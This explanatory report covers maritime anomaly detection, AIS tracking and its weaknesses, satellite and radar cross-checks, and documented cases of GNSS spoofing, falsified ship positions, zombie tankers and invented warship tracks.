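# How reliable is AI anomaly detection at sea when ships and signals deceive?

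## How ships are tracked and where automated detection comes in

Maritime anomaly detection is the automated search for ships that behave in unexpected ways. Coast guards, navies and commercial analysts use software to search radio reports, radar returns and satellite images for the small number of ships that a person should look at, such as a tanker that stops in open water for no clear reason or an object on radar that has sent no radio report. An anomaly may be innocent, result from faulty equipment, or be an attempt to deceive.

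Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which produces more data than any team of people could read. *Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026) uses a public dataset for the coast of the United States that holds roughly 222 million AIS reports from 33,635 vessels in January 2024, or about seven million reports a day. Most detection methods either start from AIS or check other data against it, although AIS was designed for a different purpose.

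### What AIS is for and what it sends

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, launched AIS with three technical bodies. Its first purpose was to help the officer on watch avoid collisions, according to *AIS Data Vulnerability Indicated by a Spoofing Case-Study* (2021). IMO's *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024) still lists collision avoidance first, followed by two uses on shore: informing coastal states about a ship and its cargo, and helping traffic controllers manage busy waters. Agencies now also use the broadcasts to monitor fisheries, investigate accidents and look for smuggling, and satellites pick up the signals far from land.

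The carriage rule, which took full effect at the end of 2004, covers all passenger ships, all ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, and cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on domestic ones. Crews must keep the equipment running at all times, but IMO's *AIS transponders* lists an exception where international agreements protect navigational information. A flag state (the country that registers the ship) may also exempt certain ships altogether, so a ship that is not transmitting is not necessarily breaking the rules.

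Smaller boats often carry cheaper Class B equipment, which transmits at lower power and less often than the Class A equipment on large ships. In the American data, 91% of pleasure craft and 75% of fishing vessels used Class B, while 99% of cargo ships used Class A. Tracks of fishing vessels are therefore sparser and less accurate, which makes illegal fishing harder to catch.

An AIS station sends three main kinds of information. Static data describe the ship: its IMO number, call sign, name, dimensions and type. Dynamic data give its position, course, speed, heading and navigational status, such as "at anchor". Voyage data cover draught, hazardous cargo, destination and expected arrival. Under the IMO standards, a ship sends static data every six minutes and dynamic data every three minutes at anchor, every 12 seconds at up to 14 knots, and as often as every two seconds when it is moving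 fast and turning. According to *AIS Cybersecurity* (Levy, Gudess and Hendler, 2026), each position report carries only 168 bits and is sent in a slot of about 27 milliseconds.

Sensors fill in some of these fields, and people type in others. The typed entries are often poor enough that all 27 European Union states, the European Commission and several shipping bodies asked IMO to revise its guidance to crews. Their proposal, ICS's *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use of shipborne* (2026), covers the destination, arrival time and draught fields. Mistakes in the stated destination will affect any detector that compares it with the ship's course, and most of these mistakes are probably not attempts to deceive.

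### Two numbers for one ship

One of the two easily confused identifiers that ships carry is the Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), a nine-digit radio identity included in every AIS message. Its first three digits show which national administration is responsible for the ship. *Assignment and use of identities in the maritime mobile service* (2026), the International Telecommunication Union's current rulebook, tells administrations to give a ship a new MMSI when it changes flag. They may also give an old number to another ship, normally after it has been out of use for at least two years. A ship can therefore legitimately have several MMSIs over its life, including ones that previously belonged to other ships.

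The IMO number identifies a ship's hull and stays the same through every change of name, flag, owner or type. It consists of the letters "IMO" and seven digits, which owners must mark permanently in a visible place on the hull or superstructure. The scheme is compulsory for passenger ships of at least 100 gross tonnage and cargo ships of at least 300. It does not apply to warships or pleasure yachts. The latest revision, IMO (2025), added a duty for flag states to check the central database periodically and report inconsistencies.

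Tracking relies mainly on the MMSI, which is a problem because the MMSI is less permanent than the IMO number. Position reports include the MMSI but not the IMO number, which is sent in a separate static message. Tracking software therefore links positions by MMSI and adds the IMO number later, if it has arrived. The IMO number it adds may also be wrong.

### Why a receiver cannot verify a message

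Every AIS message includes a short checksum, which lets a receiver detect whether noise corrupted the bits on the way, but not whether the contents are true. The sender fills in the MMSI, and Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, point out that nothing in the protocol ties it to the transmitter that sent it. AIS messages carry no signature or key, and a receiver cannot challenge the sender to prove its identity.

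The position in an AIS message comes from the ship's receiver for GNSS, the general name for satellite navigation systems such as GPS. If that receiver computes a false position, the AIS unit broadcasts it. A ship with an honest crew and working equipment can then appear miles from its true location. A shore station receives the same well-formed message it would get if the crew had falsified the position, so AIS alone is often not enough to distinguish the two cases.

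Under the stricter IMO standards of 2024, equipment installed from 1 January 2029 should detect attempts to disable it and prevent unauthorised changes to its data. Only a manufacturer's authorised agent should be able to change the IMO number. These measures protect the unit aboard the ship, but they don't add a signature that a distant receiver could check, and older installations may stay in service.

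### Sources that do not depend on the ship's report

AIS data cannot be verified from AIS alone, so agencies compare it with data from sensors that observe the ship from outside. The oldest of these is coastal radar, which sends out pulses and times their reflections. It does this roughly every two seconds in the systems that Grimm and colleagues describe, producing a dense track whether or not the ship broadcasts AIS. Radar shows that something is there and how it moves, but not its name. It covers only waters near the coast, and crowding and interference around ports make mistakes more likely.

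Satellites cover the waters farther out. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from radar echoes, by night and through cloud, and ships show up as bright spots on the sea. Optical satellites take ordinary pictures, which are much easier for people to interpret, but they need daylight and a clear sky. The size of ship each can detect depends on how sharp the image is. The European Space Agency's *Ship detection* gives about 4 metres for the sharpest commercial SAR and more than 50 metres for medium- or high-resolution SAR. The best optical images show ships of 5 to 10 metres and can distinguish one type of vessel from another.

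Sharper satellite images cover less sea. The *Copernicus Maritime Surveillance Product Catalogue* (2019), which describes the European Maritime Safety Agency's (EMSA) satellite service for public authorities, lists a radar image with 25-centimetre detail that covers about 4 by 4 kilometres. An analyst who wants to see small boats must therefore already know roughly where to look. A satellite image also captures a single moment, so it shows where a ship was but gives little indication of where it came from.

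A newer group of satellites detects any radio emissions, including those from a ship's radar and communications equipment. They work in darkness and in any weather, and one pass can cover up to 300,000 square kilometres. However, Grimm and colleagues cite commercial specifications of about one kilometre accuracy in the best conditions and about three hours between detections. A ship at 12 knots moves 36 nautical miles in that time. The signal does not identify the ship, and one ship with several transmitters may produce several detections.

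People on a patrol boat, an aircraft or another ship's bridge can also read the name and IMO number off a ship's hull. This is the most direct way to connect a physical ship to its permanent identity, but they have to be close enough, at the right time and in decent visibility.

An object that appears in one of these sources but matches no AIS track is an unmatched detection. It may be a dark vessel, meaning a ship that is not broadcasting AIS, whatever the reason. ESA's *Tracking maritime traffic* treats such ships as possible signs of illegal activity and grounds for further investigation, and the evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion. The two newest Sentinel-1 radar satellites also carry AIS receivers, so the image and the ship reports come from one platform. The second of these, Sentinel-1D, launched in November 2025, according to ESA's *Ariane 6 launches Sentinel 1D* (2025).

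### One ship through the pipeline

Under the rules, a cargo ship travelling at 12 knots sends its position by AIS every 12 seconds. A shore station can typically receive these messages from up to about 40 nautical miles away. Beyond that, reception depends on satellites and is patchier. Even near land, the stored data has longer gaps than the rules would produce. For the American cargo ships, the average gap between messages was most often two and a half to three minutes, possibly because reception was limited or because someone had thinned the data.

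The next step is to clean the data. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring* (2026) uses ship reports to look for interference with satellite navigation, and it removes two faults before any analysis. The first arises when two ships broadcast the same MMSI at the same time. If software joins their positions into one track, the track jumps back and forth across the map even though both ships are moving normally. The second arises when old messages are repeated late. A position report gives its time only as the second within the minute, as *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) explains, so an old message can easily be mistaken for a new one.

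Cleaning the data requires judgement about what counts as an error. For their experiment, Grimm and colleagues discarded tracks with implausible speeds and cut the rest wherever a gap exceeded about nine minutes, because they needed tracks whose true course was certain. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in an operational system the same rules would discard some of the behaviour analysts are looking for.

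The cleaned track then goes to association, where software decides which radar echo, image spot or radio detection belongs to which AIS track. Combining sources like this is called sensor fusion. The software has to estimate where the cargo ship was when the satellite passed, and the match may fail if the last AIS report is old or distant. According to EMSA's *The system reports an uncorrelated vessel*, an "uncorrelated" vessel with a reporting ship right beside it is probably that same ship. When it is, a matching error has turned an honest ship into a suspected dark vessel.

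Grimm and colleagues measured how often matching succeeds, using simulated radio detections placed around real AIS positions with an average error of one kilometre. When more than one ship was a candidate, a simple rule that favours the nearest track in space and time was right about 90% of the time. Their more elaborate statistical model reached 86% at best. All the ships in the test had clean, continuous tracks, so real traffic is probably harder to match.

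Scoring follows. A detector, often a machine learning model, gives the ship a number for how unusual it looks, and an alert goes out if the number passes a threshold. Machine learning also enters earlier, since neural networks trained on labelled pictures find the ships in satellite images in the first place. Three measures describe how well such systems do:

- The false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that a detector flags.
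- Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct.
- AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random true case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A detector's false alarm rate can change when its threshold or operating conditions change. Abdul Razak and colleagues built a detector that recognises ships' transmitters from small quirks in their signals and tested it on recordings from the Istanbul Strait. At least ten days after learning the known ships, and with its threshold reset on recent traffic, it caught 88.8% of unfamiliar transmitters with a false alarm rate of 5.3%. Its AUC was 0.956. With the original threshold, the false alarm rate would have been 20.9% for the same model and ships. Precision also depends on how rare real cases are, and when they are rare enough, most alarms are false even from a good detector.

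If our cargo ship triggers an alert, the alert goes to an analyst, usually with a confidence level. EMSA's catalogue uses a scale from 1 to 100% and labels detections from 50 to 74% "high confidence", so an analyst who sees only the label could mistake an even chance for near certainty. The analyst can look up the ship's history, check other sensors or request another image. According to the catalogue, even urgent image requests need 48 to 72 hours' notice, although operators can redirect an optical satellite they have already booked to look at something radar has just detected. Someone with authority then decides whether to radio the ship, send a patrol or do nothing.

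### Why a strait is harder

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula, is a chokepoint, a narrow passage that traffic cannot easily avoid. It is the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea, and roughly 20% of the world's oil passes through it. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* gives its width as 21 miles at the narrowest point and its normal traffic as 130 to 150 transits a day, or about one every ten minutes. Many of the ships are enormous and need kilometres to slow down or turn.

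Both facts make every stage of the pipeline harder. A one-kilometre error is harmless in the open ocean, where only one ship may be close enough to match a detection, but in a busy lane several ships may be that close. Time is also short. EMSA commits in its catalogue to delivering satellite products 20 to 50 minutes after the satellite passes, and in 50 minutes a ship at 12 knots covers 10 nautical miles, about half the width of the strait. Coastal radar and lookouts are faster. Scientific American reports that interference with satellite navigation has periodically forced crews in Hormuz to steer by eye since at least June 2025, and that war has since made the interference much worse. Those crews can also use their ship's radar if it does not take its position from GPS.

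## Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres above the Earth, so a transmitter much closer to a ship can overpower their signals. Jamming drowns out the signals and leaves the receiver unable to compute its position. GNSS spoofing sends counterfeit signals that make the receiver compute a false position.

*Above Us Only Stars* (2019), a report by C4ADS, an American non-profit that studies conflict and security, divides spoofing by its purpose. In denial-of-service spoofing, the sender wants to make satellite navigation useless in an area, and people on board can usually see that something is wrong. In deception spoofing, the sender tries to lead a ship or aircraft astray without anyone noticing. In a controlled experiment in 2013, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin led a superyacht several degrees off course without setting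 off an alarm, as the captain made small corrections to stay on what looked like the right course. Every case that C4ADS documented in Russia, Crimea and Syria was denial-of-service spoofing.

### The traces each one leaves

A jammed receiver has no position to pass on, so a ship's AIS reports stop or become irregular. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) points out that a spoofed receiver still appears to work. Its reports keep arriving, but with the wrong coordinates. The false positions often form a coherent track, and many ships in the same area may show similar false movements at once. The size of the error also helps distinguish spoofing from signals reflected off nearby surfaces, which typically shift a position by metres, while spoofing can shift it by kilometres.

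On 29 January 2026, ships off California showed both gaps and apparent jumps in their AIS tracks. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that seven ships approaching Long Beach radioed in GPS outages within an hour. At least one ship's AIS went silent for most of that time, probably because its receiver had no valid position. At least seven ships appeared to jump, including a container ship whose reported speed briefly passed 100 knots. Aircraft and fixed stations on land recorded anomalies in the same hour, so faulty equipment on the ships is an unlikely explanation. The Coast Guard identified a GPS test as the likely cause, and all the ships reached port safely.

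The traces of jamming and spoofing are sometimes hard to tell apart. According to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens*, a receiver that repeatedly loses and regains its signal can produce a jagged track, which may resemble a spoofed one. Some operators also switch AIS off when interference starts, and reception can fail for ordinary reasons. A gap in one ship's reports is therefore weak evidence of jamming, whereas a dozen ships' tracks forming the same circle over land would be much stronger evidence of spoofing.

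### Honest crews with false positions

In most of these cases the crew has done nothing wrong, and the ship's AIS is transmitting the receiver's error. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that experienced crews recognise the problem when their screen shows them on land. Other ships' false positions are harder to deal with, because a captain who sees hundreds of ships circling on the chart display can't tell from it where they are or what they are about to do.

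False positions can also cast suspicion on ships that have done nothing wrong. Inside GNSS warns that automated compliance systems may mistake a false track for a port call or an entry into territorial waters. If the false position is at an Iranian oil terminal, software that looks for sanctions breaches could flag a tanker that was never there.

A ship affected by outside interference may later falsify its own position. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) describes a probable case involving the tanker *Skipper*. For 33 minutes on 5 July, outside interference made ships' positions circle at an oil terminal near Bidkhun in Iran. SkyTruth concluded that the *Skipper*'s operators probably began to falsify its location themselves a few hours later. That night, a radar satellite detected no ship at the position the 333-metre tanker was broadcasting.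 This proves that the position was false but not that the operators falsified it, because a ship spoofed by someone else would also be missing from its broadcast position. The case for deliberate falsification depends more on the track, which did not look like the movement of a real ship.

### From the Black Sea to Shanghai

GNSS spoofing of ships drew public attention in June 2017, when the navigation system of the merchant ship *Atria* showed it at Gelendzhik Airport, on Russia's Black Sea coast, about 20 kilometres from its actual position. More than two dozen other ships reported similar trouble that day.

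C4ADS searched AIS records for more ships that had reported positions at civilian airports. It found 9,883 suspected instances of spoofing, affecting 1,311 commercial ships, between February 2016 and November 2018. Earlier public estimates had put the number of ships at about 450 or fewer. The new count was probably too low, since the search would miss any spoofing that made ships appear somewhere other than an airport, or that happened where no ships were present to record it. Over 94% of the detected activity was near Gelendzhik, Sochi and Saint Petersburg, and C4ADS acknowledges that heavy traffic may partly explain this.

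Air defence is one likely motive for spoofing. Manufacturers program some commercial drones to stay away from airports, so a drone given a false position at an airport may land or turn back. In Syria, C4ADS and its university partners traced signals to Russia's Khmeimim airbase, which already had advanced air defences. Another likely motive is protecting officials. In remote places such as Arkhangelsk, Vladivostok and Kerch, nearly all the brief episodes coincided with visits by President Vladimir Putin. This evidence is circumstantial, but the pattern repeated often enough to be fairly persuasive.

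The signals could affect ships without being aimed at them. C4ADS found no evidence that the senders were targeting particular receivers, and Russian-flagged ships were among the most affected. At least 7,910 of the instances involved ships outside Russian territorial waters.

Spoofing was later reported in other regions. In 2019 C4ADS published evidence of spoofing at Shanghai, where ships' reported positions formed large rings on the bank of the Huangpu river. People at a navigation conference that September called them "crop circles", according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Mystery GPS 'Crop Circles' in Shanghai* (2019). In April 2024 more than 100 cargo ships appeared to jump to Beirut airport, according to Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf*. Israel was then using spoofing widely to defend itself against missiles.

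### Hormuz in 2025 and 2026

Interference in the Strait of Hormuz began before it made headlines. In a worldwide search for spoofing zones, Raymaker and colleagues found persistent spoofing there in AIS data from late November 2024 to early February 2025.

Jamming and spoofing became far more visible in June 2025, when Israel and Iran began firing missiles at each other. Most published counts come from commercial tracking companies, which don't all count the same thing. One of them, Windward, put the number of affected ships in the Gulf at nearly 1,000 since the start of the conflict, according to gCaptain's *Phantom tankers GPS interference roils Gulf shipping*. Tracking data for one of these ships, the tanker *Front Tyne*, showed it in Russian farmland and then near Bidkhun, the Iranian town where the *Skipper*'s position would later circle.

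Windward's figure then rose to about 1,600, including small craft, over the weekend of 21 and 22 June. At the peak, nearly a quarter of all vessels in the region had their navigation disrupted at least once in 24 hours. The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025) calls this jamming, as much of the press did. But its picture from 26 June, when a ceasefire was already in effect, shows the AIS signals of a dozen ships circling over a refinery near Bandar Abbas, which points to spoofing. Freight News' *UKMTO warns of AIS jamming in Red Sea region* reports that in October Qatar's transport ministry suspended all navigation for about two days because of GPS problems, then allowed it again in daylight.

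The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Windward soon counted more than 1,100 ships in the Gulf affected by interference with satellite navigation within 24 hours. Ships appeared to be at airports, inland and over a nuclear power plant, and some appeared to trace large circles while they were standing still. Lloyd's List, using its own company's tracking data, counted 655 affected ships between 28 February and 2 March. Its three-day total is well below Windward's one-day total, probably in part because it counted only ships that carry cargo.

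The 655 ships in the Lloyd's List data had 1,735 interference events, or two to three each on average, and a typical event lasted three to four hours. On 10 March the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which issues security advisories to merchant ships, reported more than 600 disruption events in 24 hours. JMIC is an official body, but it drew this figure from open-source monitoring and reports from shipping, so the figure may not be independent of the commercial trackers.

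Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reports that a new pattern appeared that same day. The tracking company MarineTraffic saw ships off Ras Al Khaimah, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), appear to sail in straight lines towards the strait when they were not making those journeys. MarineTraffic noticed that the tracks conflicted with the headings the ships were reporting and with other movements at the same time. A false track at sea towards a busy strait is harder for software to discard than one that puts a ship on a runway. The energy data firm Kpler said it had stepped up its monitoring to filter out false crossings.

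Experts disagree about who was responsible. Humphreys was "quite certain" in March that Iran was doing the spoofing. Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Lloyd's List that the most likely source of the new hotspots was neighbouring countries defending themselves against Iranian strikes, although he also thought Iran was trying to deny use of the strait. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* says both sides were probably interfering. About 600 of the incidents in the Lloyd's List data involved ships off the UAE and just over 80 involved ships off Iran, but the transmitters may have been some distance from the affected ships.

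Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) gives missile and drone attacks, rather than interference, as the main reason ships stopped crossing the strait.

Interference had eased by late June as traffic picked up, according to UNN's *Трафік через Ормузьку протоку неухильно зростає, а GPS-перешкод стає менше* (2026). The truce collapsed in July, but in August the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British office that collects reports from merchant ships, still put reports of interference below their March peak and described physical attacks as the greater concern. The fall in reports is hard to interpret because crews may stop reporting a problem they have got used to.

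The latest accounts suggest that interference is rising again. On 12 November JMIC (2026) said that it had increased in the Gulf and was continuing in the strait. Five days later an article in The National, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026), put the number of affected ships at up to 1,000 a day. JMIC's figures for that month show about 34 crossings of the strait a day with American assistance and at most a few dozen others. If the count of 1,000 is right, most of those ships must have been elsewhere in the region, and many were probably at anchor.

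### Did interference cause the accidents?

A false AIS track shows what a ship's receiver computed, but not what the people on the bridge believed or did. This makes it hard to prove that interference caused a particular accident.

The *MSC Antonia*, a 304-metre container ship, ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. *Spoofing grounding* (Maritime Risk International, 2025) reports that the ship's AIS track had jumped large distances beforehand and at one point placed it some 80 kilometres inland. Several ships had reported GPS interference in the Red Sea the day before the grounding. Raymaker and colleagues later found the same spoofing pattern at the same location in data from January 2025. Together, these reports are good evidence that someone was interfering with satellite navigation in the area and that the interference affected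 the ship's receiver.

It is less clear that this put the ship aground. In *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, Schuler (2025) reports that an executive at Pole Star Global, another tracking company, reviewed the available data and attributed the grounding to "GPS jamming", but described fake signals, which is spoofing. Windward had reached a similar view, but both companies relied on tracking data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Raymaker and colleagues also attribute the grounding to spoofing, but they cite earlier accounts and did not investigate the accident themselves.

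Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that the ship's operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed the cause and that the source of the signals was unknown. No official investigation report seems to have appeared since. A position 80 kilometres inland would be unlikely to fool anyone on board. A smaller error that showed the ship in deep water when it was close to the shoal would have been more dangerous, but none of these accounts establishes which position the crew was steering by. The accounts also disagree on where the voyage began. Schuler names a port in Sudan, while W.E. Cox's *New Casualty* (2025), a notice from a claims firm, names Port Said in Egypt.

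There is a preliminary official finding on the second accident. Just after midnight on 17 June 2025, the tanker *Front Eagle*, carrying about two million barrels of oil, collided with the tanker *Adalynn* in the Gulf of Oman, outside the Strait of Hormuz. Both caught fire, and the UAE coast guard rescued the *Adalynn*'s 24 crew members. The next day, the UAE's energy ministry said the likely cause was a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. The ministry did not link the collision to the interference, according to Baird Maritime's *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says*. The *Front Eagle*'s owner, Frontline, called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict.

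The suspicion that jamming contributed to the *Front Eagle*'s collision comes mainly from timing. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* describes persistent interference with the ship's navigation on its way out of the Gulf, and Kpler's data showed the ship on land in Iran two days before the collision. But interference was affecting hundreds of ships in the region that week, and very few of them collided. The crews could also have judged the distance between the ships by radar and by eye.

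The ministry's finding does not rule out interference either, because a false display can lead an officer to misjudge a situation. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports that the *Front Eagle* made a sharp right turn, and that a video of the AIS plots shows both ships turning towards each other just before they collided. Those plots depend on the same satellite positions that the interference may have corrupted. Large ships carry voyage data recorders, which store the radar picture and the voices on the bridge. The recordings could show why the *Front Eagle* turned, but they do not appear to be public.

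## False positions, borrowed identities and invented ships

GNSS spoofing deceives a ship's receiver, whereas AIS falsification means broadcasting false AIS data to deceive people monitoring ship traffic. A crew that falsifies its own position normally knows where the ship really is.

The false part can be a real ship's position, its identity, or the existence of any ship at all.

| | What is false | Who causes it | Who is misled | What a satellite image shows at the reported position |
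|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS spoofing | Position | An outsider | The ship's receiver, then everyone reading its AIS | No ship |
| Falsified position | Position | Usually the ship's operators | Outside observers | No ship |
| Falsified identity | Name, MMSI or IMO number | Usually the ship's operators | Outside observers | A ship, possibly of the wrong size or shape |
| Invented ship | The whole track | Possibly someone with no ship | Outside observers | No ship |

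As in the *Skipper*'s case, an image of empty sea can't show who is responsible for a false report. In the best-documented cases of invented ships, there may have been no radio broadcast, only false reports in the networks that collect AIS data on shore. These cases still count as AIS falsification here, because a person looking at a tracking map can't tell whether a report was broadcast.

### What "AIS spoofing" means in the press

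Journalists use "AIS spoofing" for all four rows of the table, and specialists don't agree on a narrower meaning. *Unmasking the Deception* (Spriggs, 2026), by a data scientist at the tracking company Lloyd's List Intelligence, defines it as deliberately falsifying a ship's location. But the same company's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* also counts stolen and invented IMO numbers as spoofing. *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg story on gCaptain, describes spoofing as sending false tracking or navigation data, which is broad enough to include counterfeit satellite signals.

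Using "spoofing" loosely can put the blame on the wrong people. If a compliance database records "spoofing" against a tanker, the crew may have lied about its position, or someone else's transmitter may have fed the ship a false one. A MarineLink story covers both the jamming of ships and the sanctioned tanker *Xi Wang Mu*, which appeared to be at a Hindu temple in India "when it spoofed its location". The tanker's operators may have falsified its position, but GNSS spoofing by others also makes ships appear on land when their crews have done nothing wrong. The sanctions give the operators a motive but don't prove that they did it.

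### Real ships in false positions

On 27 August 2026 the Russian-flagged oil tanker *Pirop* appeared at the same time in two places about 800 kilometres apart off the Turkish coast. One was near the Bosporus, the strait at the mouth of the Black Sea. The *Pirop* belongs to the "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry Russian oil despite Western sanctions. The Financial Times reported the case in October, and FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) reprints a news account of the newspaper's findings.

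Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London found at least 12 sanctioned tankers broadcasting false positions in the Black Sea, six of which appeared in two places at once, according to h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026). The false positions all froze at 08:13 UTC and did not vary at all, although waves and currents shift a ship's coordinates slightly even at anchor. One faulty unit might freeze like this, but a dozen are very unlikely to fail in the same minute. Outside interference is also unlikely, since it would probably have affected other ships nearby.

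The double appearances seem to have been a side effect of a new Turkish rule requiring ships passing through the Bosporus to transmit their location. To comply, some tankers briefly broadcast their true position while the false one was still being transmitted.

The reports suggest two motives. One is to evade sanctions, since European and British authorities have listed nearly 700 tankers over the past two and a half years. The other is to hide from Ukrainian drones. Ukraine's government said in late September that it had attacked more than 300 Russian vessels in 11 weeks. Brigitte Diaconu, research director at Lloyd's List Intelligence, told the Financial Times that both probably played a part.

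For these ships, avoiding drones seems the stronger motive. Nearly all had moved to the Russian flag within the past year, and h.ua reports that most had anti-drone nets and metal frames. A tanker that is already under sanctions and openly flies the Russian flag has less to gain from hiding its trade. This is an inference from the ships' appearance, though, and none of the accounts quotes an owner or crew member.

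Satellite radar provides firmer evidence in the earlier case of the tanker *Tivy Gold*. The ship was missing from 11 radar images that covered its reported positions between 18 February and 1 April 2023, according to Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that analyses ship-tracking data. It showed up normally before, between and after the periods of false positions. At around 180 metres long, it was too big for the radar to miss. Shore antennas hundreds of miles from its reported position were also picking up its broadcasts. Outside interference is a poor explanation for a false position that lasts for weeks.

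### Real ships with borrowed identities

In June 2026 the tanker *Rich Starry* made repeated voyages through the Strait of Hormuz under the IMO number of another ship, the *Bow Clipper*, which a yard in Alang, India, had dismantled between January and August 2025. Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, revealed this on 30 November (Teige, 2026, *Iran-Linked Tanker Used a Norwegian Ship's ID*). The US Treasury had sanctioned the *Rich Starry* in March 2023, when its name was *Full Star*, which gave its operators a reason to use another identity.

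The press calls such vessels "zombie ships". *Russian 'zombie' tanker sanctioned by US sails through English Channel* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes a researcher who describes one as broadcasting the IMO number of a scrapped or deregistered ship. Its reported position may be accurate. Software that looks only for impossible movements would then find nothing wrong, but a check against a register that records scrapped ships should raise an alarm immediately.

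Images are the strongest evidence that a vessel is a zombie ship, meaning one that uses the identity of a scrapped ship. In 2025 a tanker carrying Venezuelan oil was using the identity of the *Varada*, which shipbreakers in Bangladesh had demolished in 2017. Bloomberg News compared satellite images of this ship and three others, which were using the names *Gema*, *Alana* and *New Inspiration*, with old photographs of the original vessels. It found major discrepancies in every case, according to Insurance Journal's *Zombie Ships Are Fast Becoming a Feature of Venezuelan Oil Trade* (2025).

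Without a picture of the ship, analysts can't rule out an error in the scrapping record. The tanker *Pablo* exploded off Malaysia in 2023 and reappeared in tracking data the following year. Experts told The Star, in *Re-appearing dark fleet vessel underlines zombie ship challenge* (2024), that another tanker was probably using its identity. Ships sold for scrap are sometimes put back into service, but the *Pablo*'s condition made that unlikely.

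Published counts are rough. Lloyd's List found close to 30 vessels of various types using scrapped ships' IMO numbers. Some months later Samir Madani, co-founder of the tracking service TankerTrackers.com, counted more than 50 tankers with fake identities. The practice was probably growing, but the two counts measure different things, since a fake identity need not come from a scrapped ship. Lloyd's List's *From zombie tankers to fake IMO numbers* describes tankers that use the identities of ships still in service, and others with numbers that appear in no official register. Lloyd's List Intelligence has also seen vessels use the IMO numbers of ships still under construction.

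Taking the identity of a working ship also harms that ship's operators, who may have to answer for voyages it never made. Sometimes two vessels appear to swap identities. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026) describes a tanker carrying sanctioned Russian oil that met a fishing vessel off the British Isles. After they parted, each appeared on tracking systems as the other.

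A ship using a false identity can still be caught if it broadcasts its true position. *HMS Defender* (Bateman, 2021) reports an example from Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst at Global Fishing Watch. A vessel wanted by Interpol for illegally catching toothfish had mixed up its identifiers with those of other ships, but it kept broadcasting its real location. Analysts passed the location to the Indonesian Navy, which captured the vessel.

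Port inspections don't always catch a stolen identity, even though an inspector can go aboard and look for the number marked on the hull. Malaysiakini's *'Zombie tankers' with stolen identities passed Malaysian port checks eight times* (2026), published two days after NRK's report, describes such failures. Norwegian shipowners have asked IMO to act, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norwegian Shipowners Call on IMO to Address ID Theft of Scrapped Vessels* (2026).

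False flags are a related but separate fraud, in which a ship claims to be registered in a country that never registered it. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* that IMO has identified 587 such vessels. A ship with a false flag can still broadcast its true position and IMO number, but some zombie ships also use false flags. The *Rich Starry* had also claimed the flag of Malawi, which says it never authorised the flag for ocean-going ships. Adding the 587 to a count of zombie ships would count some ships twice.

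### Tracks with no ship behind them

Bergman, who worked for both Global Fishing Watch and the environmental group SkyTruth, was used to seeing ships in impossible places. Until about 2021, he could always assume that a real vessel somewhere was sending the signals. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, his account of the investigation, describes tracks for which he could no longer assume that.

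The first invented ships were harmless groups of sailing boats that appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, although the data attributed their reports to shore antennas with a range of about 60 miles at most. The boats were entries in simulated races run by a website. Their made-up positions had reached a public tracking site and spread from there to companies that sell AIS data. Nobody seems to have been trying to fool a navy, but the episode showed that a realistic track could get into commercial data without a real ship.

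Then the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter reported that nine Swedish Navy vessels had appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February 2021. The navy confirmed that the positions were false. Bergman worked with two AIS providers and found a pattern in the messages that distinguished the false tracks from genuine ones. He then searched a worldwide database for it.

The search flagged nearly 100 naval vessels between 27 August 2020 and 15 July 2021. Most of the suspected tracks were in the Baltic and other northern European waters, with some later ones in the Black Sea. According to BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*, 11 of the ships belonged to the Royal Navy. Two were Russian, and the rest came from NATO countries or their allies.

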